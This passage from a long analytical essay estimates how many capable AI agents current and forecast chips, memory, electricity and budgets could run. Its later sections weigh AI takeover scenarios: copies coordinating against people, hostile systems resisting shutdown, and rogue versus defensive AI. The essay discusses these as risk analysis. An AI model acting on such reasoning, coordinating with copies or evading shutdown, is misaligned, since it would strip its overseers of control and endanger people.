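- memory traffic: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Total output stops rising at 869 sessions, and adding more only slows every session down. If each session reads 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to 130.

These are ideal times. Epoch AI corrected its calculation against 111 real test runs of a closely related model, which cut the output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Dividing its worldwide totals by 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed it thought users would accept, gives the number of sessions:

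| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Sessions at once | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The middle row agrees well with AA-AgentPerf, which used a different model but a similar average context and found 57.5 agents per chip. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents because Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens before writing anything. A working agent has already processed most of its context and keeps the results in its cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a second benchmark built on coding sessions, reports that over 95% of the context in such sessions was already in the cache, with contexts of up to a million tokens. Rereading a cache still takes up memory and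 bandwidth, but it avoids most of the arithmetic.

For their headline numbers, Li and Bye also assume that every chip runs agents, but companies need many chips for training, experiments and other products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It puts OpenAI's share at around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about a ninth of the January total.

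As a rough check on revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That would run 7 to 34 million agents on top models, which would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. AI companies' revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. So even a fifth of the hardware could run more agents than customers seem likely to pay for at those prices. Prices may fall, and Li and Bye say there could be a glut. They also note that slow data centre construction could delay the use of chips already made.

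### An agent-hour is not a human hour

The factor of 4.2 converts one kind of time into another and doesn't depend on how good the agent's work is.

At 30 tokens a second, or 108,000 an hour, an agent writes about three and a half times as fast as a person thinks, using Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human thought. But the agent may need far more words to do the same job. If it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did, work that takes a person an hour would take the agent between 55 minutes and more than nine hours, not counting time spent reading or waiting for tools. The 139 to 718 million full-time equivalents would then become 15 million to 780 million. Newer models probably need fewer tokens, and the range applies only to software tasks that the model can complete.

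How much work each agent does also depends on the type of task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps to complete a task, and the later steps could take three times as long as the early ones. For code and documents, the post estimates that an agent produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person working without AI. Each agent would then count as many workers, though volume of output is a generous measure of work.

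Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that AI systems could not do many of the jobs people could do, however much inference compute they used, so its 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees. Running more agents does not help if they all fail at the same step of a job. Converting agents to full-time equivalents is useful for the part of a job that they can handle, and that part has been growing.

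### Lower estimates

The 01.me post estimates a much lower total, 6.8 million "digital employees" worldwide in early 2026. It starts with 6 million H200-equivalents and assumes that 60% of them run models. Each eight-GPU server produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak but averages 1,500, because a commercial service keeps spare capacity for busy periods. A digital employee needs 100 tokens a second, so a server supports 15. The post checks the result against the AI industry's revenue, which would pay for about 8 million, and the available electricity, which could power 15.4 million.

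The post's total differs from Epoch AI's count mostly because of hardware and dates. Fifteen agents on eight chips is nearly two per chip, more than the H200 ran in AA-AgentPerf at less than a third of the speed. The total is low because the post counts only installed chips, and fewer of them than Epoch AI does. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 6 million H200-equivalents is less than half of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January total. The 6.8 million figure is within the range of 3 to 18 million that Li and Bye's figures imply for the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025.

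The post also assumes that its digital employees work a 40-hour week. If the same 6.8 million agents ran day and night, they would supply the hours of about 29 million full-time employees. For 2027, the post forecasts 12.5 million digital employees on 11 million chips. This forecast includes no improvement in efficiency, on the assumption that developers will use any savings to make the agents more capable. That assumption is reasonable for the most expensive models but less plausible for the whole market, where customers can already choose much cheaper ones.

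Dean's forecast of a million copies looks lower still, but it covers only one company, and each copy thinks at 50 times human speed. Together, the copies would match the thinking time of 50 million people working around the clock, or 210 million full-time employees.

### How many agents are running now

All of these figures describe what hardware could support. The numbers of agents observed running at once are far smaller. Anthropic reportedly had about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform in September 2026. In August 2026, METR reported on a single OpenAI evaluation that involved about 1,200 agents.

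Token counts allow a rough estimate of how many agents Meta, another large user, runs at once. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If the models read 25 tokens for every one they wrote, as Epoch AI assumes, they wrote about 890,000 tokens a second. That is equivalent to about 25,000 agents writing nonstop at 35 tokens a second, or one for every three or four employees.

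OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from many customers to many models, tries to separate agents from people by scoring each customer's connection on signals such as how often it calls tools and how long it pauses between messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens in August, against 1.4 trillion for people, on a seven-day average. Agents had first overtaken people in February, and their use had since grown 14-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for people.

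More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached context that they reread. This rereading accounts for nearly all of the relative growth in token use, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenRouter. Excluding it, agents used at most about 1.1 trillion tokens. If that is a daily average, it is enough for roughly 400,000 agents writing nonstop at 30 tokens a second, or fewer if many of those tokens were new material that the agents read. The split between agents and people is uncertain, because OpenRouter puts some traffic in a third, "mixed" category, which grew 4.7-fold over the same months. OpenRouter is also only one platform, and its customers may not be typical.

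Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At 8 to 25 tokens read for each one written, the output would be enough to keep 5 to 16 million sessions writing nonstop at 35 tokens a second. That total includes chatbots, search summaries and small, cheap models, so the number of capable agents at work was well below that range.

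## Could chips, electricity or cost keep the number small?

Li and Bye estimate that the chips manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents on the most capable models. But making, powering and paying for those chips were all proving difficult in 2026, and some AI companies were turning customers away.

In a shortage, fewer agents run in a given year than customers want, and the highest bidders get most of them, but the total can still be large. For the number to stay at "only a few", the shortage would have to be far more severe than any so far. Losing 99% of those 33 million agents would still leave 330,000. The shortage would also have to put existing machines out of use, because the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could already run 3 million or more agents.

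### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both are scarce, and so is the packaging that joins them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and AMD, packages them with a process called CoWoS, which mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026) reported in July that TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity for the year and that waiting times ran into 2027. According to 虎嗅网's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, customers want about three times as much of TSMC's advanced production as it can supply. The article predicts that the shortage will last until at least 2027, because a new factory takes two to four years or longer to build.

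The memory shortage may last longer, and SK Hynix thinks it could continue until 2030. Only Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM, and all three had sold their whole output for 2026, according to Money.bg's *Само три фабрики в света държат изцяло бъдещето на AI*, a Bulgarian news report. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making it for AI chips leaves less memory for other devices. 虎嗅网 cites forecasts that the PC market will shrink by 11% in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13%. Memory makers are cautious about expanding because they have lost a lot of money by expanding too much in past booms, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of possible overcapacity later.

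The early AI boom could draw on spare chip-making capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games, and could easily switch to AI designs. That spare capacity is largely gone, so further growth depends on new factories. The main constraint may then shift again. *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that in 2030 it will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

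Supply has still grown fast. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Those shipments provide more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

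### Electricity

In 2024 and 2025 the main limit was power for data centres, but by 2026 chips had become scarcer. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction.

The power that one agent draws follows from the measurements of agents per chip. The table uses the earlier figures of 940 watts for a GB300 and 540 for an H200, doubled in the last column to allow for the rest of the data centre:

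| | Agents per chip | Watts per agent, chip and memory | Watts per agent, whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro on GB300 | 57.5 | 16 | 33 |
| V4-Pro on H200 | 1.4 | 385 | 770 |
| Top models on GB300 | 1–5 | 190–940 | 380–1,900 |

The doubling seems about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. That is about 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent, although OpenAI uses a mix of chips and a data centre doesn't always draw its full capacity. According to the same page, that capacity would power about 1.5 million average American homes. An agent on a top model therefore uses between a third and one and a half times as much electricity as one of these homes.

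If Li and Bye's forecast corresponds to 33 million GB300-equivalents, running them all would take about 62 gigawatts. The Decoder puts the power demand of all the world's AI chips in January 2026 at a little over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Adding 50 gigawatts in two years would be hard, and some of the chips might have to wait for a building and a power supply. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, so 62 gigawatts would take about 56 sites of that size.

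Local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025, by one count cited in Hindustan Times. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but more than ten other states were considering similar measures. Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity.

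Power stations worldwide generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so 62 gigawatts would be less than 2% of the world's supply. Even if the industry never got more than the 10 gigawatts it had in January 2026, it could replace its older chips with GB300s and run about 5 million agents at 1,900 watts each, or 300 million at 33 watts each. Electricity can slow growth in the number of agents, and in some places it already does.

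### Who uses the computing power

Even the leading developers have only a fraction of the world's AI chips. These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column assumes that chips worth 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
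| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the world's capacity. The rest probably ran smaller companies' models, open models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. The 16 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by then and that about three months' worth of sales had not yet been installed.

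The amount of AI hardware a company uses can differ a good deal from the amount it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, but its DeepMind lab probably uses less than half of that, because Google also rents chips to other companies and needs many for its own products.

A developer that wants to run more agents can outbid other users for existing chips long before it depends on new factories. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast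 as the whole industry.

### The compute crunch

Signs of rationing were clear by spring 2026. Anthropic limited use of its models at busy times, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power. On 20 April, the software platform GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its programming assistant. According to AI Central, Google could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, says in Financial Express' *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development* that Google sees "so much more demand" than it can serve.

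In May, Epoch AI asked whether this would get worse. It put the supply from Nvidia's newest chips at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6. It expects that supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year if the model stays the same.

Demand is harder to measure. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's staff averaged about 1 million a day each. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey said they used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If they all matched the Meta average, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, and if they all spent $300 a day, they would need about 4 billion. Google's traffic and the worldwide total have both been growing about tenfold a year.

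If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 a year. Starting from Epoch AI's figures, demand would overtake supply after these periods:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Supply, output tokens per second | From the high demand estimate | From the low demand estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
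| 128,000 | 500 million | already has | 10 months |

The calculation is weak evidence about timing because its range is so wide. It covers only about 40% of the world's computing power and counts only software engineers as customers. It also assumes the model stays the same, although newer small models can often replace older large ones. Agents with very long contexts are the most likely to run short of computing capacity. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to cheaper models while those who can afford the largest models keep using them.

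Engineers can also get more out of the chips they have. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters from memory less often. Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6- to 2-fold and includes it in its estimate. SemiAnalysis describes how operators can move part of the KV cache for agents with long contexts from HBM to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, though they have to manage the transfers efficiently.

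In a compute crunch, customers want more agents than the chips can run. Prices rise and some customers go without service, but the chips are fully occupied, so as many agents are running as the hardware allows.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw compute

Capacity for agents looks more encouraging. Epoch AI found that it grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), well above the 2.6-fold growth in peak computing power at 8-bit precision.

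The gap arises because peak computing power measures only arithmetic, while the index described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also counts memory and the links between chips. Sessions with long contexts depend heavily on both, so a chip with more memory and bandwidth can serve more of them even if its arithmetic is no faster.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved most in these respects. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, they supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents by mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power. Per unit of peak computing power, Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much capacity for agents as the average of all other chips. Growth in capacity is already slowing. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier,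 a smaller increase than in the installed total.

The forecast of a crunch still holds despite this finding. Even if supply kept growing 4.6-fold a year, tenfold annual growth in demand would raise the ratio of demand to supply by a factor of about 2.2 each year.

### What an agent-hour costs

Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and says this spending now takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, so 56 such sites would cost roughly $2 trillion, about two years of spending at that rate.

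The revenue to justify this spending does not exist yet. Stewart puts annualised revenue in October 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. If the industry spent $1 trillion every year on equipment that lasted five years, it would eventually have to write off $1 trillion a year, before paying for electricity or staff. Li and Bye note that AI companies' revenues would reach about that level by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and disappointing revenue could make investors stop funding construction.

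However, existing chips would remain after a financial crash. A company that already owns a chip is better off running it as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for even a 1,900-watt agent costs 19 cents an hour. A crash might therefore mean fewer new chips but cheaper agents.

The full cost of an agent-hour is higher. In the interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI hardware at $10 to $13 billion a year, or $1.14 to $1.48 per hour for each kilowatt of capacity. At that rate, an agent on a top model would cost between $0.43 and $2.80 an hour, and a V4-Pro agent on a GB300 about 4 or 5 cents. Scarcity can raise these costs considerably. According to AI Central, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour,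 several times what Dwarkesh Patel's figures imply for a GB300.

Published prices give another estimate. Epoch AI calculates that $300 covers 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, plus the text the model reads while producing them. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour, which costs about $7.50 with Claude and about $1.50 with Kimi K2.6. An Apple engineer who spent the whole daily allowance on Claude could run one agent day and night and a second for most of the day. Ordinary use is much lighter. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) puts it at $150 to $250 per developer a month.

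At $7.50, an agent-hour costs less than the $25 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set as the most an hour's worth of AGI work could cost. But if an agent needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did to do an hour of human work on software, that work costs $6 to $60 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.20 to $12 with Kimi K2.6. Many people earn less than $60 an hour, and the employer still has to check the agent's work and pay for failed attempts. For tasks that agents do reliably, the price is already low enough for companies to run very many agents.

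### Falling prices and rising bills

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on what is held constant. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They counted both the price per token and the number of tokens each model used, so a model with a low price per token didn't look cheap if it needed many tokens to reason. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year.

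Their most striking example comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling by 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year.

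Better chips explain little of this fall in price. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which works out to roughly 1.5-fold a year. The price of renting an H100 rose about 30% between November 2025 and the following spring, while the price of reaching a given benchmark score kept falling. Most of the fall must come from smaller models, better software or thinner profit margins. Smaller models and better software let the same chips do more work, but thinner margins only shift money from sellers to buyers. The cost of real work may also have fallen more slowly than the cost of running benchmarks.

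Staying at the frontier has become more expensive. Training costs for the most advanced language models have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Epoch AI reports. Using the best models has also become more expensive, because developers have raised scores partly by spending more on each question. On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, performance improved only about half as fast when the cost per question was held fixed.

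These trends are compatible because existing capabilities get cheaper while new, expensive ones arrive. The trend in the cost of a typical task is less clear, because users keep giving agents longer and harder work. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. According to Epoch AI, the value of their coding agents' work at public prices was recently doubling about every month. Such spending can rise quickly even while each task gets cheaper.

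### How far physics allows efficiency to go

All the limits so far depend on today's machines. Physics sets a more permanent one, which Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how efficient AI chips could become. An operation at 8-bit precision takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps bring the total to about 10. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, roughly three million times the 10^13 or so that the best chips reach now. The paper describes this as a ballpark estimate and forecasts only about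 a 200-fold gain from the present kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Even the 200-fold gain would cut the power needed by the most demanding agent in the earlier estimate from 1,900 watts to about 10.

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so capable thought needs little power, however much computing the brain does. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, five times as much as the chips in Forethought's estimate. If it performs 10^21, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's upper figure, it gets 5 × 10^19, slightly more than Forethought's limit allows. So the brain either performs far fewer than 10^21 operations per second or erases fewer bits per operation than a chip does.

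The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics doesn't require intelligence to use too much power to exist in large numbers. At that rate, one gigawatt would be enough for about 50 million minds. The brain doesn't show whether engineers can match its efficiency with silicon, or how soon.

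## Would AI systems be outnumbered by people?

By headcount, people will probably outnumber capable AI agents for several more years. Li and Bye of Epoch AI estimate from memory shipments that 33 to 171 million agents could be running on top models by the end of 2027, compared with a world population of about 8 billion. But an agent can run day and night and writes faster than a person thinks, so comparing hours or speed gives different answers.

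The last three columns of the table name the larger side, or "unclear" where the low and high estimates for agents fall on either side of the human figure:

| Measure | Agents on top models | US knowledge workers (100 million) | US population (342 million) | World population (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 33–171 million | unclear | people | people |
| Running time in 40-hour weeks | 139–718 million | agents | unclear | people |
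| The same, at 3.6 times the speed of human thought | 0.5–2.6 billion | agents | agents | people |
| The same, by the work done | 15–780 million | unclear | unclear | people |

The third row assumes 30 tokens a second and counts each token as equal to one token of human thought. The fourth row is a better measure of work. It assumes that agents need as many tokens as GPT-5 did for software tasks.

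A 40-hour week is a reasonable basis for comparing agents with employees, but in a conflict people could act during all their waking hours, about 112 a week. An agent running nonstop has only 1.5 times as many hours. On that basis, the agents' running time equals the waking hours of 50 to 257 million people.

If all the agents ran on DeepSeek's cheaper V4-Pro, they would still number less than a quarter of humanity, but together they would run for about 8 billion 40-hour weeks, one for every person alive. The bank Barclays estimated that there would be 1.5 to 22 billion agents the following year, according to the news report *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?*. It expected most of them to run on models such as Llama and DeepSeek's R1, which are far weaker than today's best. Even a capable agent loses its speed advantage when it has to use software designed for people, and 01.me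 rates an agent that fills in forms or works in Excel as equal to one person at most.

Even if AI systems were far fewer than the world's workers, they could outnumber the people in a single field. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated 7 million digital workers, which was more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. The leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees between them, so if all 7 million digital workers had worked on AI research, they would have outnumbered those employees by 700 to one.

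The human population barely changes, while the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of agents on top models grew at that rate after 2027, it would pass 8 billion within three to five years. A shortage of electricity would probably prevent this. At 380 to 1,900 watts each, 8 billion agents would need 3,000 to 15,000 gigawatts, and the world's power stations generate about 3,500. If each agent needed only 33 watts, as one running V4-Pro on recent chips does, the total would be about 260 gigawatts. Agents on top models could outnumber people only if they became much more efficient.

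### When small groups beat large ones

Being in the majority has not always protected people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 the Aztec empire, with millions of inhabitants, had fallen. But the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, inflicting heavy losses. Most of the army that took the city the next year came from the Aztecs' local enemies, above all the Tlaxcalans, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders.

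So a small group can win if it has allies and its opponents are divided or weakened. We can't judge from cases like this how often that happens, because people remember the astonishing victories and forget most of the small expeditions that failed. Such cases are also a poor guide to AI systems, which could not live off the land.

### Karnofsky's argument

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks who would win if AI systems, each about as capable as a person, attacked people. He sets aside why they would attack.

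His starting population of several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. It would still be only 5–10% of the world's working-age population, so people would begin with a large majority. He expects that majority to shrink because the copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. They might then number in the billions and have an economy at least as large as the human one. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

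The argument requires the systems to be numerous, to control resources of their own and to act together.

The hardware forecast for 2027 would run fewer AI systems than Karnofsky starts with, and many companies would share that hardware. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The same share of Li and Bye's total would run 4 to 19 million agents on top models. More efficient software could raise that number quickly, but expanding the hardware takes years. The growth Karnofsky describes is therefore plausible, but it would probably be slower than he suggests.

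The condition about resources is harder to meet. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people get most of their power from society and little from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI system could learn much of what society knows by reading, but it might not be able to own property, vote or hold a job. If a company sells the system's work and keeps the money, the system gains nothing it could use against anyone. Karnofsky's argument works only if the copies control what they earn, which they might not, even if they are good at earning it.

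Grace also doubts that a few superhuman systems could overpower everyone. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, working on it. Similarly, *Counting AGIs* predicts that if human-level AI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world just after its arrival would be "virtually unchanged". But if power comes from large organised groups, a large organised group of AI systems is a more serious concern, and Grace accepts that many systems together could achieve a great deal.

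On her account, the important things are how much thinking the systems do in total and how much of it serves aims of their own. If one in a thousand of Li and Bye's agents worked against people while the rest did their jobs, that would be 33,000 to 171,000 agents, roughly the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce. It is unclear whether that many agents could achieve as much as the same number of people. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well they can divide and recombine their work.

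### Would the copies act together?

*Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an article on the introductory website AISafety.info, responds to the objection that "there are more of us". It argues that people are unlikely to have the advantage in "effective numbers", because AI systems could think faster, copy themselves and coordinate more easily.

Speed gives AI systems a smaller advantage over people than a comparison of transistors and brain cells suggests. The researcher Andrew Critch says that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells and that digital minds might eventually run that much faster than people. But a language model needs about 100 billion operations to produce one token, so it does not think faster than people by the same factor. Even at 300 tokens a second, Nvidia's fastest service level, it is only about 36 times as fast as human thought.

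The case for coordination is better. Copies of a model have the same parameters and training, and they can exchange long messages in seconds. They might even coordinate without communicating. If two copies each had to decide whether to join a risky plan that works only if both join, each could reason that the other, with the same parameters and information, would make the same choice. Two people would have to guess at each other's courage and loyalty. AISafety.info calls this kind of coordination between copies superrational cooperation.

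In practice the copies would have different information. After a day's work, each would have read different files and followed different instructions, and models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies could easily reach different decisions. Their similarity could also help people. If training makes a model reliably honest, it makes every copy reliably honest, and if one copy falls for a trick, the others probably will too.

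People would find it harder to agree on a plan than AI systems would, but they coordinate well enough to run armies and power grids. Losing control to AI systems would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would also have an unusually strong reason to work together, a common interest they lack in most civil wars. But Karnofsky argues from civil wars and revolutions that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together, so warning signs might not leave enough time to respond.

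### AI systems on both sides

A conflict would probably not put all people on one side and all AI systems on the other, as the comparison so far has done. Rival companies and governments would have their own systems, and most of those might do what their owners wanted. People would also have help from simpler AI tools, which Grace says should count as part of human ability.

*The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist who doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, argues that systems determined to pursue different goals would be enemies. For example, a system trying to turn everything into paperclips would conflict with one trying to make staplers. The essay imagines every rogue system facing a thousand equally powerful safe ones. Making all the systems more capable would not help the rogue, since its opponents would improve too. A commenter concludes that the danger comes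 mostly from one group of agents pulling far ahead of the others. A safe system wouldn't need to match the rogue exactly, because many slightly weaker systems could stop it together.

The same essay suggests that rivalry would give people a warning. A system that expected a stronger rival soon might attack too early and fail, which would make people more careful. Another commenter objects that the warning may not help much, because people are in serious trouble anyway if the coming rivals are also hostile, and hardly need the warning if the rivals are safe.

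Karnofsky responds that the balance-of-power argument fails if AI systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate against people. The total numbers and resources on each side would then decide the outcome. According to a footnote in AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, several hostile systems might hold each other in check and leave people unharmed, or they might agree on how to divide the world among themselves.

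The disagreement is largely about whether systems from different developers would fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each train a model with a 10% chance of turning out hostile. If the chances are independent, all five will be hostile in only one case in 100,000. If hostility depends entirely on a flaw in a training method that all five developers use, all five will be hostile in one case in ten. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to safety, because a hundred million copies of five models provide at most five independent checks, and fewer if the developers used similar data and methods.

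Safe systems also have to be able to defeat dangerous ones. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* points out that attack may be easier than defence, for example if infecting people is much easier than curing them. Making a defensive system safe may also reduce its performance. If the defensive systems joined forces, they might stop every dangerous system, but they would then hold an alarming amount of power.

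Another difficulty is how much freedom people would have to give such defenders. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario in which people had switched off the AI systems that might have opposed the rogue. It suggests that defenders would need to be capable enough, and free enough of restrictions, to fight the rogue on equal terms. Keeping those systems running would give people allies only if the systems' owners could trust them with that freedom.

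### Who keeps the machines running?

AI systems depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts, and are concentrated in few places. By the earlier estimate, the chips in Li and Bye's forecast would fill about 56 data centres the size of the one at New Carlisle. Each would hold 600,000 to 3 million agents running on top models. A lasting power failure at one site would stop all of its agents at once, which would be harder to do to any human population of that size.

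*The bullseye framework* stresses that people do not need computers or electricity to live or to wage war, and that they can delete an AI system at any point in its development. The first claim is true of humanity as a whole but not of a modern city, where water pumps, food refrigeration and hospitals all need power. Shutting off electricity to stop AI systems would also kill people. Switching off only the data centres would do less harm, but that harm would grow as businesses and public services came to rely on AI agents.

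Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would make things harder for hostile systems, but he expects a large population of them to find a way to protect itself. Stopping a copy does not destroy the model, since anyone with its parameter file and suitable hardware can start another. People would have to keep the hardware out of use.

Protecting the machines from a shutdown would not keep them running for long. The factories that make AI chips and their memory need human workers and suppliers in many countries. If AI equipment lasts about five years, systems cut off from those factories would lose roughly a fifth of their hardware each year. They could not replace it until robots could run the mines, factories and power stations. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such robots.

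## Do many copies achieve more than a few?

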